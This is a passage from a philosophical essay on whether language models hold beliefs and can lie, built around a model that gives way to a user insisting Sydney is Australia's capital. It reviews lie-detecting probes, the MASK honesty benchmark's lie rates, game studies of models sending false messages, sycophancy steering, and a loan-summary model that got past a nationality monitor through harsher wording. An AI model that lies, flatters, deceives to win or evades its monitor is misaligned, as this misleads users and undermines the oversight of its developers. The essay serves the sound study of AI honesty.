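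In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to solve the labelling problem by using 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, so that they verifiably believed the opposite of what they said. He verified these beliefs from the reasoning each model wrote out before answering. He also compared four lie detectors. All four did better on more capable models when tested on prompted lies across 31 models of very different sizes. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the two probes and a detector based on word probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest replies counted equally.

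Cooney acknowledges that his way of verifying hidden beliefs gave that detector an advantage, because it favoured beliefs that showed up in the written reasoning. The reasoning also may not reveal what a model believes. Chalmers cites evidence that models often misdescribe why they gave an answer. Cooney concludes that present lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. Nobody can yet use a probe to determine whether the model in the Canberra conversation was lying.

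### The case for beliefs

Failing to find a reliable belief detector doesn't show that there are no beliefs to detect. Goldstein and Levinstein ask what existing philosophical theories require for a system to have beliefs. They begin with representation, since a system that can't represent Australia can't believe anything about its capital.

Informational theories require an internal state to carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke does about fire. Successful probes are evidence of that. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required the state to affect what the system does, and editing the Othello board seems to show such an effect. He further required the state to take part in something like ordinary reasoning. As evidence of this, Goldstein and Levinstein cite, among other things, a model that first memorised examples of a kind of addition and then learned a general method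 for it. Structural theories say that representations must mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map do. When researchers showed GPT-3 how some reds corresponded to numerical colour codes, it could work out the codes for blues, which suggests that it represented some of the relations between colours.

On another family of theories, what a state represents depends on what evolution selected it to track. A toad has states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Training keeps parameter settings that improve a model's predictions, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough to natural selection for these theories to apply to models. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. For example, some models that learn "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". But they conclude that language models represent the world, and meet the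 conditions for doing so to a higher degree than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

On nearly every theory, belief also requires a disposition to act. Part of believing it's raining is being ready to take an umbrella if you want to stay dry. A chatbot mostly produces text, but this may not be a serious limitation, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. Models that work as agents can also break a programming task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It's natural to explain this by what they believe about the code and what they are trying to do. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and they typically start each session afresh. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether models have the dispositions that belief requires.

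They think the most serious threat may be instability, because small changes in a prompt can change what a model says. One reply is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary from person to person because it doesn't always say what it believes. On this second view, the model in the Canberra case was probably lying, and its inconsistency is evidence of that. But we would expect the same inconsistency from a system with no belief about the matter. To choose between the two explanations, we need evidence of the belief or the goal other than the changing answers, and the probes have so far failed to provide it.

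Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), reject this procedure of checking models against theories of mind. They start from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that answering questions requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief, so chatbots have beliefs. Critics commonly reply that chatbots make things up, or lack bodies or goals of their own. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also make mistakes and reason badly but still have beliefs, and that the supposedly missing features either aren't missing or aren't necessary.

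These replies work against anyone who thinks a few silly errors prove that language models have no beliefs. The argument's starting point, that chatbots answer questions, is less secure. Someone who accepts Mallory's make-believe account would say that chatbots answer only in the sense that a character in a game does. Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with a modern model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a better performance might just produce a stronger illusion.

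Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) consider the view that a language model is like a library, which contains meaningful sentences without meaning anything by them. This view can explain why even a model's new sentences are meaningful, because their words inherit meanings from the people who wrote the training text. New names are harder to explain. Suppose a user describes an unusual pattern in her data, and the model invents a name for it and keeps using the name correctly. No earlier author used that name for that pattern, so it's unclear how the name came to refer to it, unless the model meant the pattern by it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that beliefs, desires and intentions would explain such cases. They rely on the view that a system has these states if they explain its behaviour well, so their argument may not persuade someone who thinks that having them also requires the right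 internal states. The argument is also about what a model means by a word, and a model might mean Canberra by "Canberra" without having any settled view about whether it is the capital.

### The case against

Murray Shanahan, a co-author of the role-play account, had already warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against taking words like "knows" and "believes" too literally when applied to language models. They can be convenient shorthand, as when people say a satnav thinks the car is in a field. But in his view, a bare language model asked for the capital of Australia only produces words that are likely to come next, without judging what is true.

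Herrmann and Levinstein object that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we developed true beliefs about many things along the way. Keeping track of the truth could likewise help a model predict text. You would probably predict the next line of a physics textbook better if you understood some physics.

This answers the claim that a text predictor *couldn't* have beliefs, but it leaves some of Shanahan's worry unanswered. People write many false things, so a good predictor has to track what the writer of a passage would say, and the truth helps only where writers know it. On familiar facts such as Australia's capital, what writers say is mostly true, which is why it's so hard to tell whether a probe has found truth or popular opinion. Later training favors tracking the truth when it rewards correct answers,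 but works against it when raters reward agreement.

Another argument against such beliefs is that models have only been exposed to words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus fails when the other islander describes a catapult she has invented, because it has never encountered anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a representation needn't come from direct contact, since cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. Many models now also process images. The reply seems sufficient for the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, since most people who know this also know it only from words.

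The philosopher Grace Helton holds that you believe something only if you could give it up given strong contrary evidence. A model might seem unable to do this because its parameters stay fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adjust to new information within a conversation. In the Canberra case, though, the model adjusted too easily, since the user insisted but offered no evidence. If a person dropped a claim that readily, you might wonder whether she had ever believed it.

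A review by Freire and colleagues finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them. Belief is a standard example of an intentional state, though this finding doesn't mention it specifically. The review also reports Goddu and colleagues' view that current models have no beliefs, and says that outputs mainly come from computational pattern processing. Freire and colleagues accept that models develop structured internal representations, but argue that being able to decode information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it robustly or appropriately. The Othello experiment partly answers this objection for a board game, but there is much less evidence that models use representations of whether ordinary sentences are true. The review's finding is also compatible with Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion that the question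 remains open, and the two sides disagree partly about who has the burden of proof.

### Information, belief and insincerity

Some of the disagreement may be about how much the word "belief" requires. Chalmers points out that we can say a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without deciding whether it has a mind. He proposes to describe AI systems using "generalized" versions of propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. The generalized versions don't require a mind. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that would list what a system takes to be true and what its goals are from moment to moment.

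A log of the Canberra conversation would need to show that the model still judged Canberra to be the capital while aiming to agree with the user. Finding that the concepts "Sydney" and "capital" are active wouldn't be enough, because they would be active whether the model accepted or rejected the claim that Sydney is the capital. Probes for truth don't reveal goals either. Researchers at Anthropic did find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models, that becomes active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that this could mean the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but it could just as well mark a habit, since a person can be sycophantic without thinking of it as sycophancy.

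It is easier to show that a language model has information than to show that it has a belief or is insincere. The model has the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but so does an encyclopedia. To have a belief, the model must also represent the claim as true in a fairly coherent way and use that representation in what it does. To be insincere, it must still have the belief when it says the opposite.

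Chalmers thinks that if a model gives the same answer however you ask, this suggests a belief, true or false. If its answer depends on the prompt, it seems to make different judgments at different times and to have no stable belief. If a model answered "Canberra" to a hundred different wordings of a question and gave way only to an insistent user, there would be fairly good reason to think it believed that answer beforehand. But we couldn't determine whether the belief survived the user's objection, either from the model's answer to a neutral prompt or with present lie detectors.

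The business plan is a harder case because researchers train and check probes on settled facts, and whether a plan is brilliant isn't one. Even if a probe worked perfectly on capital cities, researchers would need further justification to trust its reading of the model's internal assessment of the plan.

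## Is a belief real if assuming it predicts what the model does?

Current probes can't reliably show what a model believes. Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems, because we can find out whether a system has beliefs without looking inside it. People attribute beliefs to one another all the time without examining brains. Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this practice, and on his theory a chatbot could have lied about Sydney even if no probe ever found a belief in it.

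### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, you predict what it will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. If you knew the state of every transistor in a chess computer, you could in principle calculate which move would appear on the screen, though it would take far too long to be useful.

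The design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers intended. If you read in the manual that the program looks six moves ahead, you can predict, without knowing anything about its chips, that it will miss a trap that takes seven.

In the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, then predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. If you assume it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen, you predict that it will move the queen. You don't need to know its wiring or read its manual, but the prediction fails if the program has a bug, and then you have to go back to one of the other stances.

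The first two stances help less with a language model. Researchers can compute a model's reply from its parameters, but Worden (2026) points out in *AI and World Models* that the only way to predict anything from billions of connection weights is to run the network. Running it gives you the reply "Sydney" but no information about the next conversation. The design stance helps more, because developers know how they trained the model and may know that raters preferred replies that agreed with them, but they have no list of what the model learned.

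From the intentional stance, you might say that the model knows the capital is Canberra, wants the user's approval and expects to get it by agreeing. Programmers reason this way every day. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it *thinks* he is using one software tool when he is using another. He mentions the right tool in his prompt and tries again. Eleni Angelou, in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, calls the stance "practically indispensable" for evaluating models by their behaviour.

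### Useful or true?

The claim that the intentional stance is useful is different from the claim that a system has beliefs because the stance reliably predicts what the system does. Navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, and this works very well, but there is no such sphere.

Freire and colleagues present the intentional stance as a strategy of treating a system *as if* it had beliefs. Using the strategy doesn't commit anyone to the claim that the systems it predicts well really have beliefs, but Dennett accepted that claim. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as writing in 1981 that anything this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and classes him with Donald Davidson as an interpretationist. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a precise version from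 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, according to which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if you can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

Dennett defended this view by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair really has a centre of gravity, and falls over when you tip that point past its legs, but you couldn't find the point by sawing the chair open. He thought that talk of beliefs likewise describes a real pattern in what a system does rather than a hidden part of it. That makes the navigators' sphere a bad comparison, because the sphere was supposed to be an object and astronomers found that it didn't exist.

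This makes it much easier for a model to have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism requires no particular internal states and no consciousness. An interpretationist can therefore accept that the probes failed and still say that the model believed the capital was Canberra. Smith and his co-authors similarly allow that an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but deny that it is necessary.

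In the best-known counterexample, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the next one. You could predict it very well by treating it as an intelligent person, but it seems to believe nothing. An interpretationist can reply that no such machine could exist, since the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. That is true, but the example was meant to test what belief is, and I suspect most people who consider it conclude that how a system produces its behaviour matters too.

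### Two explanations of "Sydney"

One explanation of the model's reply, from the design stance, is that training made it agree with insistent users. Another, from the intentional stance, is that it knows the user is wrong but wants approval. Both can be true. Training might have made the model agree by giving it something like a desire for approval, as evolution got people to eat ripe fruit by giving them a taste for sugar. The explanations conflict only if the first means that the model simply has a habit of agreeing when users insist, whether or not agreement is likely to win their approval.

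Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe that it does, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned only the habit.

The Canberra case allows a similar test. Suppose the user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, but mentioned earlier that they can't stand people who back down when they are right. A model that knows better and wants approval will stand by Canberra, because that is now the way to get approval. A model with only a habit of agreeing will still say Sydney, but so will a model that the user has persuaded, so this test can't tell persuasion from habit. To separate those two, you might ask the model to book the user's flight to a meeting at the national parliament.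 If it has been persuaded, it should book Sydney. If it still believes Canberra is the capital, it has a reason to book Canberra, or at least to raise the matter, since the user would be unhappy to land in the wrong city. A habit of agreeing leads to no clear prediction about bookings.

The results could still be hard to interpret. If the model stands by Canberra in the first test, someone could say that it has a slightly more complicated habit of agreeing unless the user has asked for frankness. Further tests might require more exceptions. Eventually "it wants approval" would be a much shorter description of the same behaviour, and an interpretationist would say that this is what it means to want approval.

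But a sophisticated result doesn't show that the model planned it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might only have learned a reflex of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, because the task was so narrow.

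### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder tested how well assuming that a model has beliefs predicts what it does. They treat a belief as a latent variable, a quantity you can't observe directly but can estimate from its effects. In each case, they assume the model has a single degree of belief in a claim, *z*, between 0 and 1. If this describes the model well, you should be able to estimate *z* from some of its answers and use it to predict the others.

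Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds of problem, and asked them 16 different questions about every case. In the first kind, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher.

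Three of the questions were about how likely the claim was, and thirteen required a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one, the model had to decide whether to accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. In another, the model had to screen the patient if the probability was at least 20%. In a third, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A consistent decision-maker who cared only about the average result would use the same cut-off in all three.

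A single number could predict almost anything if the rule that connected it to the answers were complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder kept the rule simple. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They estimated α and β separately for each question, and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. They also assumed that once you know *z*, one answer tells you nothing more about another. The number therefore has to carry everything that the answers have in common.

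Smolin and Wilder then tested the predictions on cases they had not used to fit the rule. They estimated *z* from the probability questions to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the answers to the probability questions. One measure of accuracy was the concordance index, roughly how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, they stayed accurate even for a type of decision or a subject left out when fitting the rule. When the question was about a bet, weaker models also often acted only at better odds, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

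This is good evidence for the usefulness claim. It also counts against Worden's view that success on some tests gives no grounds for expecting success on others, though Worden wants guarantees and these results are only averages. It is weaker evidence for the reality claim. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the cut-off in the question would also do very well on their test.

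The experiment also doesn't show that models speak against their beliefs. Nobody in it was insisting on an answer, so the models had no obvious reason to depart from what their *z* implied. But the method might help with the business plan, which was a problem for probes because there is no settled fact about whether a plan is brilliant. You could ask the model how likely the business is to survive for two years, whether a bank should lend it money and whether to accept various bets on it. If the answers all fitted a probability of about 10% while the model kept calling the plan brilliant, the praise would conflict with the belief that best predicted its other answers.

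### Beliefs that change with the conversation

If you know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, you can usually guess the third. Smith and colleagues point out that you can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because its desires are fairly easy to guess. Most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt. The reply "Sydney" fits equally well with a model that believes Australia's capital is Canberra and wants to please, and with one that now believes the capital is Sydney and wants to tell the truth.

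We can establish the belief in another conversation, where the model has no reason to hide it, only if the belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues think the context can change it. In the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie, since it normally gives its real name. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, even by telling it to stop role-playing. Telling it "*Pretend* you are Qwen", or giving it a far-fetched character to play, did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

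If so, the user's insistence might have changed what the model believed about Australia. The comparison is imperfect, because a model has little to go on about its own name except its instructions, whereas its training data mentioned Canberra many times. Still, it shows why the model's answer to a neutral prompt in another conversation can't establish what it believed in this one. Asking again in the same conversation can't establish that either, because a model that was lying would repeat the lie.

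A model may also have no single set of beliefs that holds across all its conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model itself. If so, an answer from another conversation is some evidence of what this entity believes, because the same model produces both, but it isn't proof.

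Smolin and Wilder's results fit this quite well. They had two models write five different lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each subject, and give five probability estimates after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, but they were generally worse predictors than answers that shared the same reasoning.

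Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that do more than talk, because their actions might reveal a belief. The clearest evidence that people are lying is often that they act on the opposite of what they say. A model that only produces text has few chances to do this compared with one that can book flights or edit files.

### Reflexes, thermostats and rival explanations

Worden objects that the intentional stance is an instinct. He argues that people infer a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, and that this inference is false for language models because nothing happens inside them except digital electronics. The instinct is certainly strong. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described chases, fights and escapes.

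But people can reach a true conclusion by instinct, and the same instinct leads them to believe that other people have minds. The beliefs they attribute should be judged by whether they predict anything new, which Smolin and Wilder checked with statistics rather than anyone's impressions. The point about electronics would also apply to people, since a complete account of the cells and chemicals in a person's brain wouldn't mention beliefs either, and we don't conclude from this that people have none.

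A more serious worry, which DeVita raises in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. You can predict a thermostat by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett joked that you could predict a lectern by saying that it wants to stay where it is. His answer was that this adds nothing to what you could already predict. You know that a lectern will stay put, and "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" covers everything the thermostat does. Nobody has a comparably short description of a language model's design, so talking about its beliefs does help predict its behavior.

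This answer makes belief seem to depend on how much the observer knows. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle could predict even people without attributing beliefs to them. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern in human behaviour. He may be right, but then thermostats have a very simple version of that pattern, and he accepted that there is no sharp line between them and us. Someone who calls a chatbot a believer on these grounds should therefore say where it falls between a thermostat and a person, because a chatbot that is only slightly more of a believer than a thermostat could hardly be called a liar.

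The hardest objection to answer is that a different set of beliefs and desires might predict the behaviour just as well. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says that he left his keycard at home. His behaviour would fit a belief that he left it in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which is right. That hardly matters for the keycard, but in the Canberra case the competing interpretations are that the model kept its belief and that it lost it, and the reply would be a lie only under the first.

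A new situation, such as the flight booking, might distinguish the two attributions. But suppose they made the same predictions in every situation anyone could devise. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are internal states would say one could still be right and the other wrong. On Dennett's view, there would be nothing more to discover, and the question of whether the model lied would have no answer.

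### Quasi-beliefs, and what they permit

Chalmers suggests a way to use the intentional stance without deciding whether interpretationism is true. A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if you can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief or desire. Interpretationists give these conditions for real beliefs and desires, but Chalmers uses them only to define the new terms, and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are also beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful, and says for instance that Anthropic's model Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare matters.

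For many purposes it doesn't matter whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. An engineer who wants to stop the model from giving in needs to know whether it still quasi-believes that the capital is Canberra, because a model that still quasi-believes the right answer probably needs a different fix from one that no longer does. The distinction does matter to a user who wants to say that the model literally lied. A "quasi-lie" could be defined as a model saying what it quasi-believes to be false and quasi-intending the user to believe it, but whether that is a lie depends on whether a quasi-belief is a belief. The new terms also don't make the evidence easier to get, since a quasi-belief can change with the conversation just as a belief can.

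The intentional stance can therefore justify explaining a reply by the model's beliefs before it can justify calling the reply a lie. If the model kept to "Canberra" whenever agreeing would annoy the user, and booked the flight to Canberra while still saying "Sydney", then "it knew better and wanted approval" would be a good explanation of its behaviour. Even people who reject interpretationism could use that explanation, but to call the reply a lie they would need some other reason to think that the model had real beliefs. An interpretationist would need no further evidence of belief. If the same tests showed that the model was trying to make the user believe the false answer, the reply would meet the traditional definition's requirements of both disbelief and intention. The definitions based on assertion would still require the model to be answerable for what it said.

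Nobody ran any of these tests in the conversation as described. The user saw one correct answer and one retraction, which fit a habit, a change of mind and a lie about equally well. On that evidence, even an interpretationist should conclude only that the model may have lied.

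## What happens when a model says what it elsewhere denies?

The user in the Canberra case had accidentally run a rough version of a test that researchers use. They ask a model a neutrally worded question and record its answer. Then they ask about the same thing in a conversation that gives the model some reason to answer differently, such as an insistent user, a role as a company's spokesperson or points in a game. If the second answer contradicts the first, they may call it a lie, deception or sycophancy, depending on what they are studying.

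A contradiction shows only that the model gave two answers that can't both be right. To call the second one a lie, you have to assume that the answer to the neutral prompt expressed a belief, that the model still had this belief when it said the opposite, and that it was presenting the second answer as true rather than playing a part the user had asked for. How safe these assumptions are depends on the test.

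### Honesty and accuracy

Many earlier tests of honesty measured knowledge instead. A model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital would lose marks for saying so, while a well-informed model that was prone to lie could score well if the test gave it no reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures knowledge and honesty separately. The test counts a model as accurate if its belief matches the facts, and as lying if its statement contradicts its belief.

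Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a question with a settled answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A human-written "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to give a wrong answer. Some prompts ask for text meant for other people, such as a press statement. Others give the model facts in private instructions and encourage it to tell the user otherwise.

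To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about the claim three times in neutral words. For yes-or-no claims they add two related questions, which a model with a real belief should answer consistently. If the answers vary, they record that the model has no belief, and nothing it says about the claim can count as a lie. Another language model classifies the position each reply takes, and treats "some people say" as taking no position. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time, so the benchmark may misjudge roughly one example in seven.

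To help rule out innocent explanations of a contradiction, the benchmark also excludes prompts that mention new evidence, which might change what the model believes, and obviously silly requests such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese". These exclusions make the benchmark better at detecting lies but less like the Canberra case, where the user's insistence was itself a claim about Australia that might have changed the model's belief. The benchmark excludes matters of opinion too, so it has no examples like the business plan.

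Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the models whose full results they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Replies that were neither lies nor openly honest were evasive or concerned claims on which the model had no stable belief. Across 27 models, those that knew more also tended to lie more. The computing power used to train a model had a rank correlation of 0.87 with its accuracy and −0.60 with its honesty (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly).

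Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that requires an intention to make someone believe the statement, but they don't test for that intention. They say it is built into the examples. Someone who asks for a false press statement presumably wants to mislead its readers, but that intention is the user's, and the user knows the statement is false. A model that writes it is a bit like a ghostwriter, who may be helping someone else to lie. This is less of a problem in the examples where the model itself gives a false answer to a user who doesn't know better.

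As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o a follow-up question about its replies that removed the pressure, for instance by releasing the model from its role. GPT-4o's judgments of whether it had lied matched the researchers' in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence that the pressure had not changed the model's belief, since the model returned to its original answer within the same conversation. It is weaker evidence that the model knew it was lying at the time, because a model asked whether an earlier statement was true can judge the statement afresh, as it would if someone else had written it.

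Newer models score much better. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking that uses 500 unpublished examples, scores each model by the percentage of examples in which it didn't lie. GPT-4o scores about 60 and the top model scores 96.28. The best score had already reached 96.13 by September 2025, according to an older copy of the ranking, Scale AI's *MASK*, so progress at the top has since been slow. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of one of Anthropic's reports, gives similar figures for Claude Mythos Preview (95.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (90.3%).

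These scores count a reply as not lying if it is evasive or if the model has no stable belief about the claim. Scale Labs puts such replies at about 25% to 35% of responses. If that holds for the top models, one that scores 96 gives a plainly honest answer only 60% to 70% of the time. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, objects that a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. Its author also worries that capable models may recognise the scenarios as fictional and behave honestly only for the test.

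The worry about role-play is the opposite one, that the benchmark counts too many lies. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results from a version of the benchmark that no longer counts a reply as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role and aware of it. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. These figures are far below Grok 2's 63%, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from the new grading.

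### False messages in a game

If a model says false things in order to mislead, it should say them more often when misleading someone would help. Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested this with simple games in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, where "unsolicited" means that nobody told the models to deceive. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, so they had less room to pick out convenient results afterwards.

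In the main game, two players each choose A or B. The model earns points if the choices match, and the other player earns points if they differ. The model chooses first and then sends a message to the other player, who can't see its choice. Suppose it chooses A and writes "I've decided to choose B." A player who believes the message will choose A to avoid a match, and the model will win.

Taylor and Bergen compared this with versions in which a false message was less useful or useless. In one, both players do best by coordinating. In another, neither player earns anything, whatever they choose. In a third, the other player has already moved, so the message comes too late to matter. A model that misreported its choices out of confusion should do so about equally often in every version.

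Each of 18 models, including GPT-4-Turbo and models from the Claude 3 and Gemma 3 families, was tested 144 times in each condition. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests also tended to misreport more. This is only a correlation, and most of the models are now old, but it fits the early results from MASK, in which models with more factual knowledge lied more.

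This design avoids one of the main problems with neutral-prompt answers, which is that a user might later persuade the model of something false, such as that the capital is Sydney. Here the false message is compared with the choice the model made a moment earlier in the same conversation, and nobody in the game tries to persuade it that it chose B. There is therefore better evidence than in the Canberra case that the model had the correct information when it wrote the false message.

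It's less clear that the message is a lie. Bluffing is often part of a competitive game, and the other player has good reason to expect it. The model could also be continuing a pattern of bluffing it learned from stories and strategy guides, without intending anyone to believe the message. Taylor and Bergen avoid this problem by defining deception without mentioning intention. By their definition, the false messages are deceptive if the other player's belief in them serves the goals in the model's instructions.

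### Agreement and praise inside the model

The same comparison of two answers underlies most research on sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used it and also examined models' internal activity. In one of their examples, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model what it thinks. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been genuine agreement. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that it couldn't be agreeing out of ignorance.

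For each of the three behaviours, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over examples that showed the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples that didn't. The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. An example whose activity lies further along this direction is more likely to show the behaviour. This method is similar to a probe but simpler, and it needs no training.

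In both kinds of agreement the model repeats what the user said, and in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, the directions for the two were nearly identical. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles, was about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

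These differences could have been idle by-products, so Vennemeyer and colleagues tried changing the model's activity while it was answering:

new activity = old activity + α × *w*

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. When the researchers pushed the model towards sycophantic agreement, it agreed with more false claims, but its agreement with true claims and its rate of praise hardly changed. Pushing against genuine agreement made it agree with fewer true claims, with little effect on the other two behaviours. They could also adjust praise with little effect on either kind of agreement. The same pattern appeared in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

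A developer who stops a model from agreeing with false claims may find that it flatters users as much as before. The experiment's result applies only loosely to the business plan, because the praise it tested was for the user, such as "You are fantastic", and Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't separate deserved from undeserved praise. Calling a weak plan brilliant is a judgment of the user's work, and it may depend on something else in the model.

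The difference between the two kinds of agreement bears on lying. If a model had come to believe that 18 − 12 is 5, you would expect its agreement to look much the same internally as when the user is right. The difference suggests that the model still has some information that the claim is false. But it could have that information without believing the claim is false, just as a junior doctor who has been convinced by a consultant's diagnosis still remembers her own. The main model also almost never agreed with a false claim until the researchers interfered, so the experiment shows more about how to produce such agreement than about what normally causes it. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement is related to honesty and deception.

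### How far should a model take the user's word?

The reply about Sydney was not a lie if the user had changed the model's mind. Changing your mind when someone contradicts you can also be sensible, because their testimony is evidence.

Some invented numbers help to show when such a change of mind would be reasonable. Suppose the model has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.9 that the capital is Canberra and 0.1 that it is Sydney. Its odds are nine to one in favour of Canberra. Suppose also that a user is four times as likely to insist on Sydney if Sydney really is the capital as if it isn't. The testimony then favours Sydney four to one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, tells the model to divide its odds by four:

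odds of Canberra = 9/1 × 1/4 = 9/4

credence in Canberra = 9/(9 + 4) ≈ 0.69

An honest updater should now be less sure, and might admit it, but should still answer "Canberra". If it had correctly updated its confidence in "Canberra" to 0.69 and then said "You're right, it's Sydney", it would be saying something it considered more likely false than true, which would meet the belief requirement in Marsili's definition of lying.

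Switching would be justified only if the evidence favoured Sydney by more than nine to one. A second, equally reliable person who independently made the same claim would bring the total to sixteen to one and lower the credence in Canberra to 0.36. If the first user repeated the claim, that would add very little, because someone who is sincerely mistaken will also repeat himself. With only two possible answers, a source that is right 80% of the time provides evidence of four to one, so a single source would justify the switch if it was right more than 90% of the time. An official notice that the Australian parliament had moved might also justify it.

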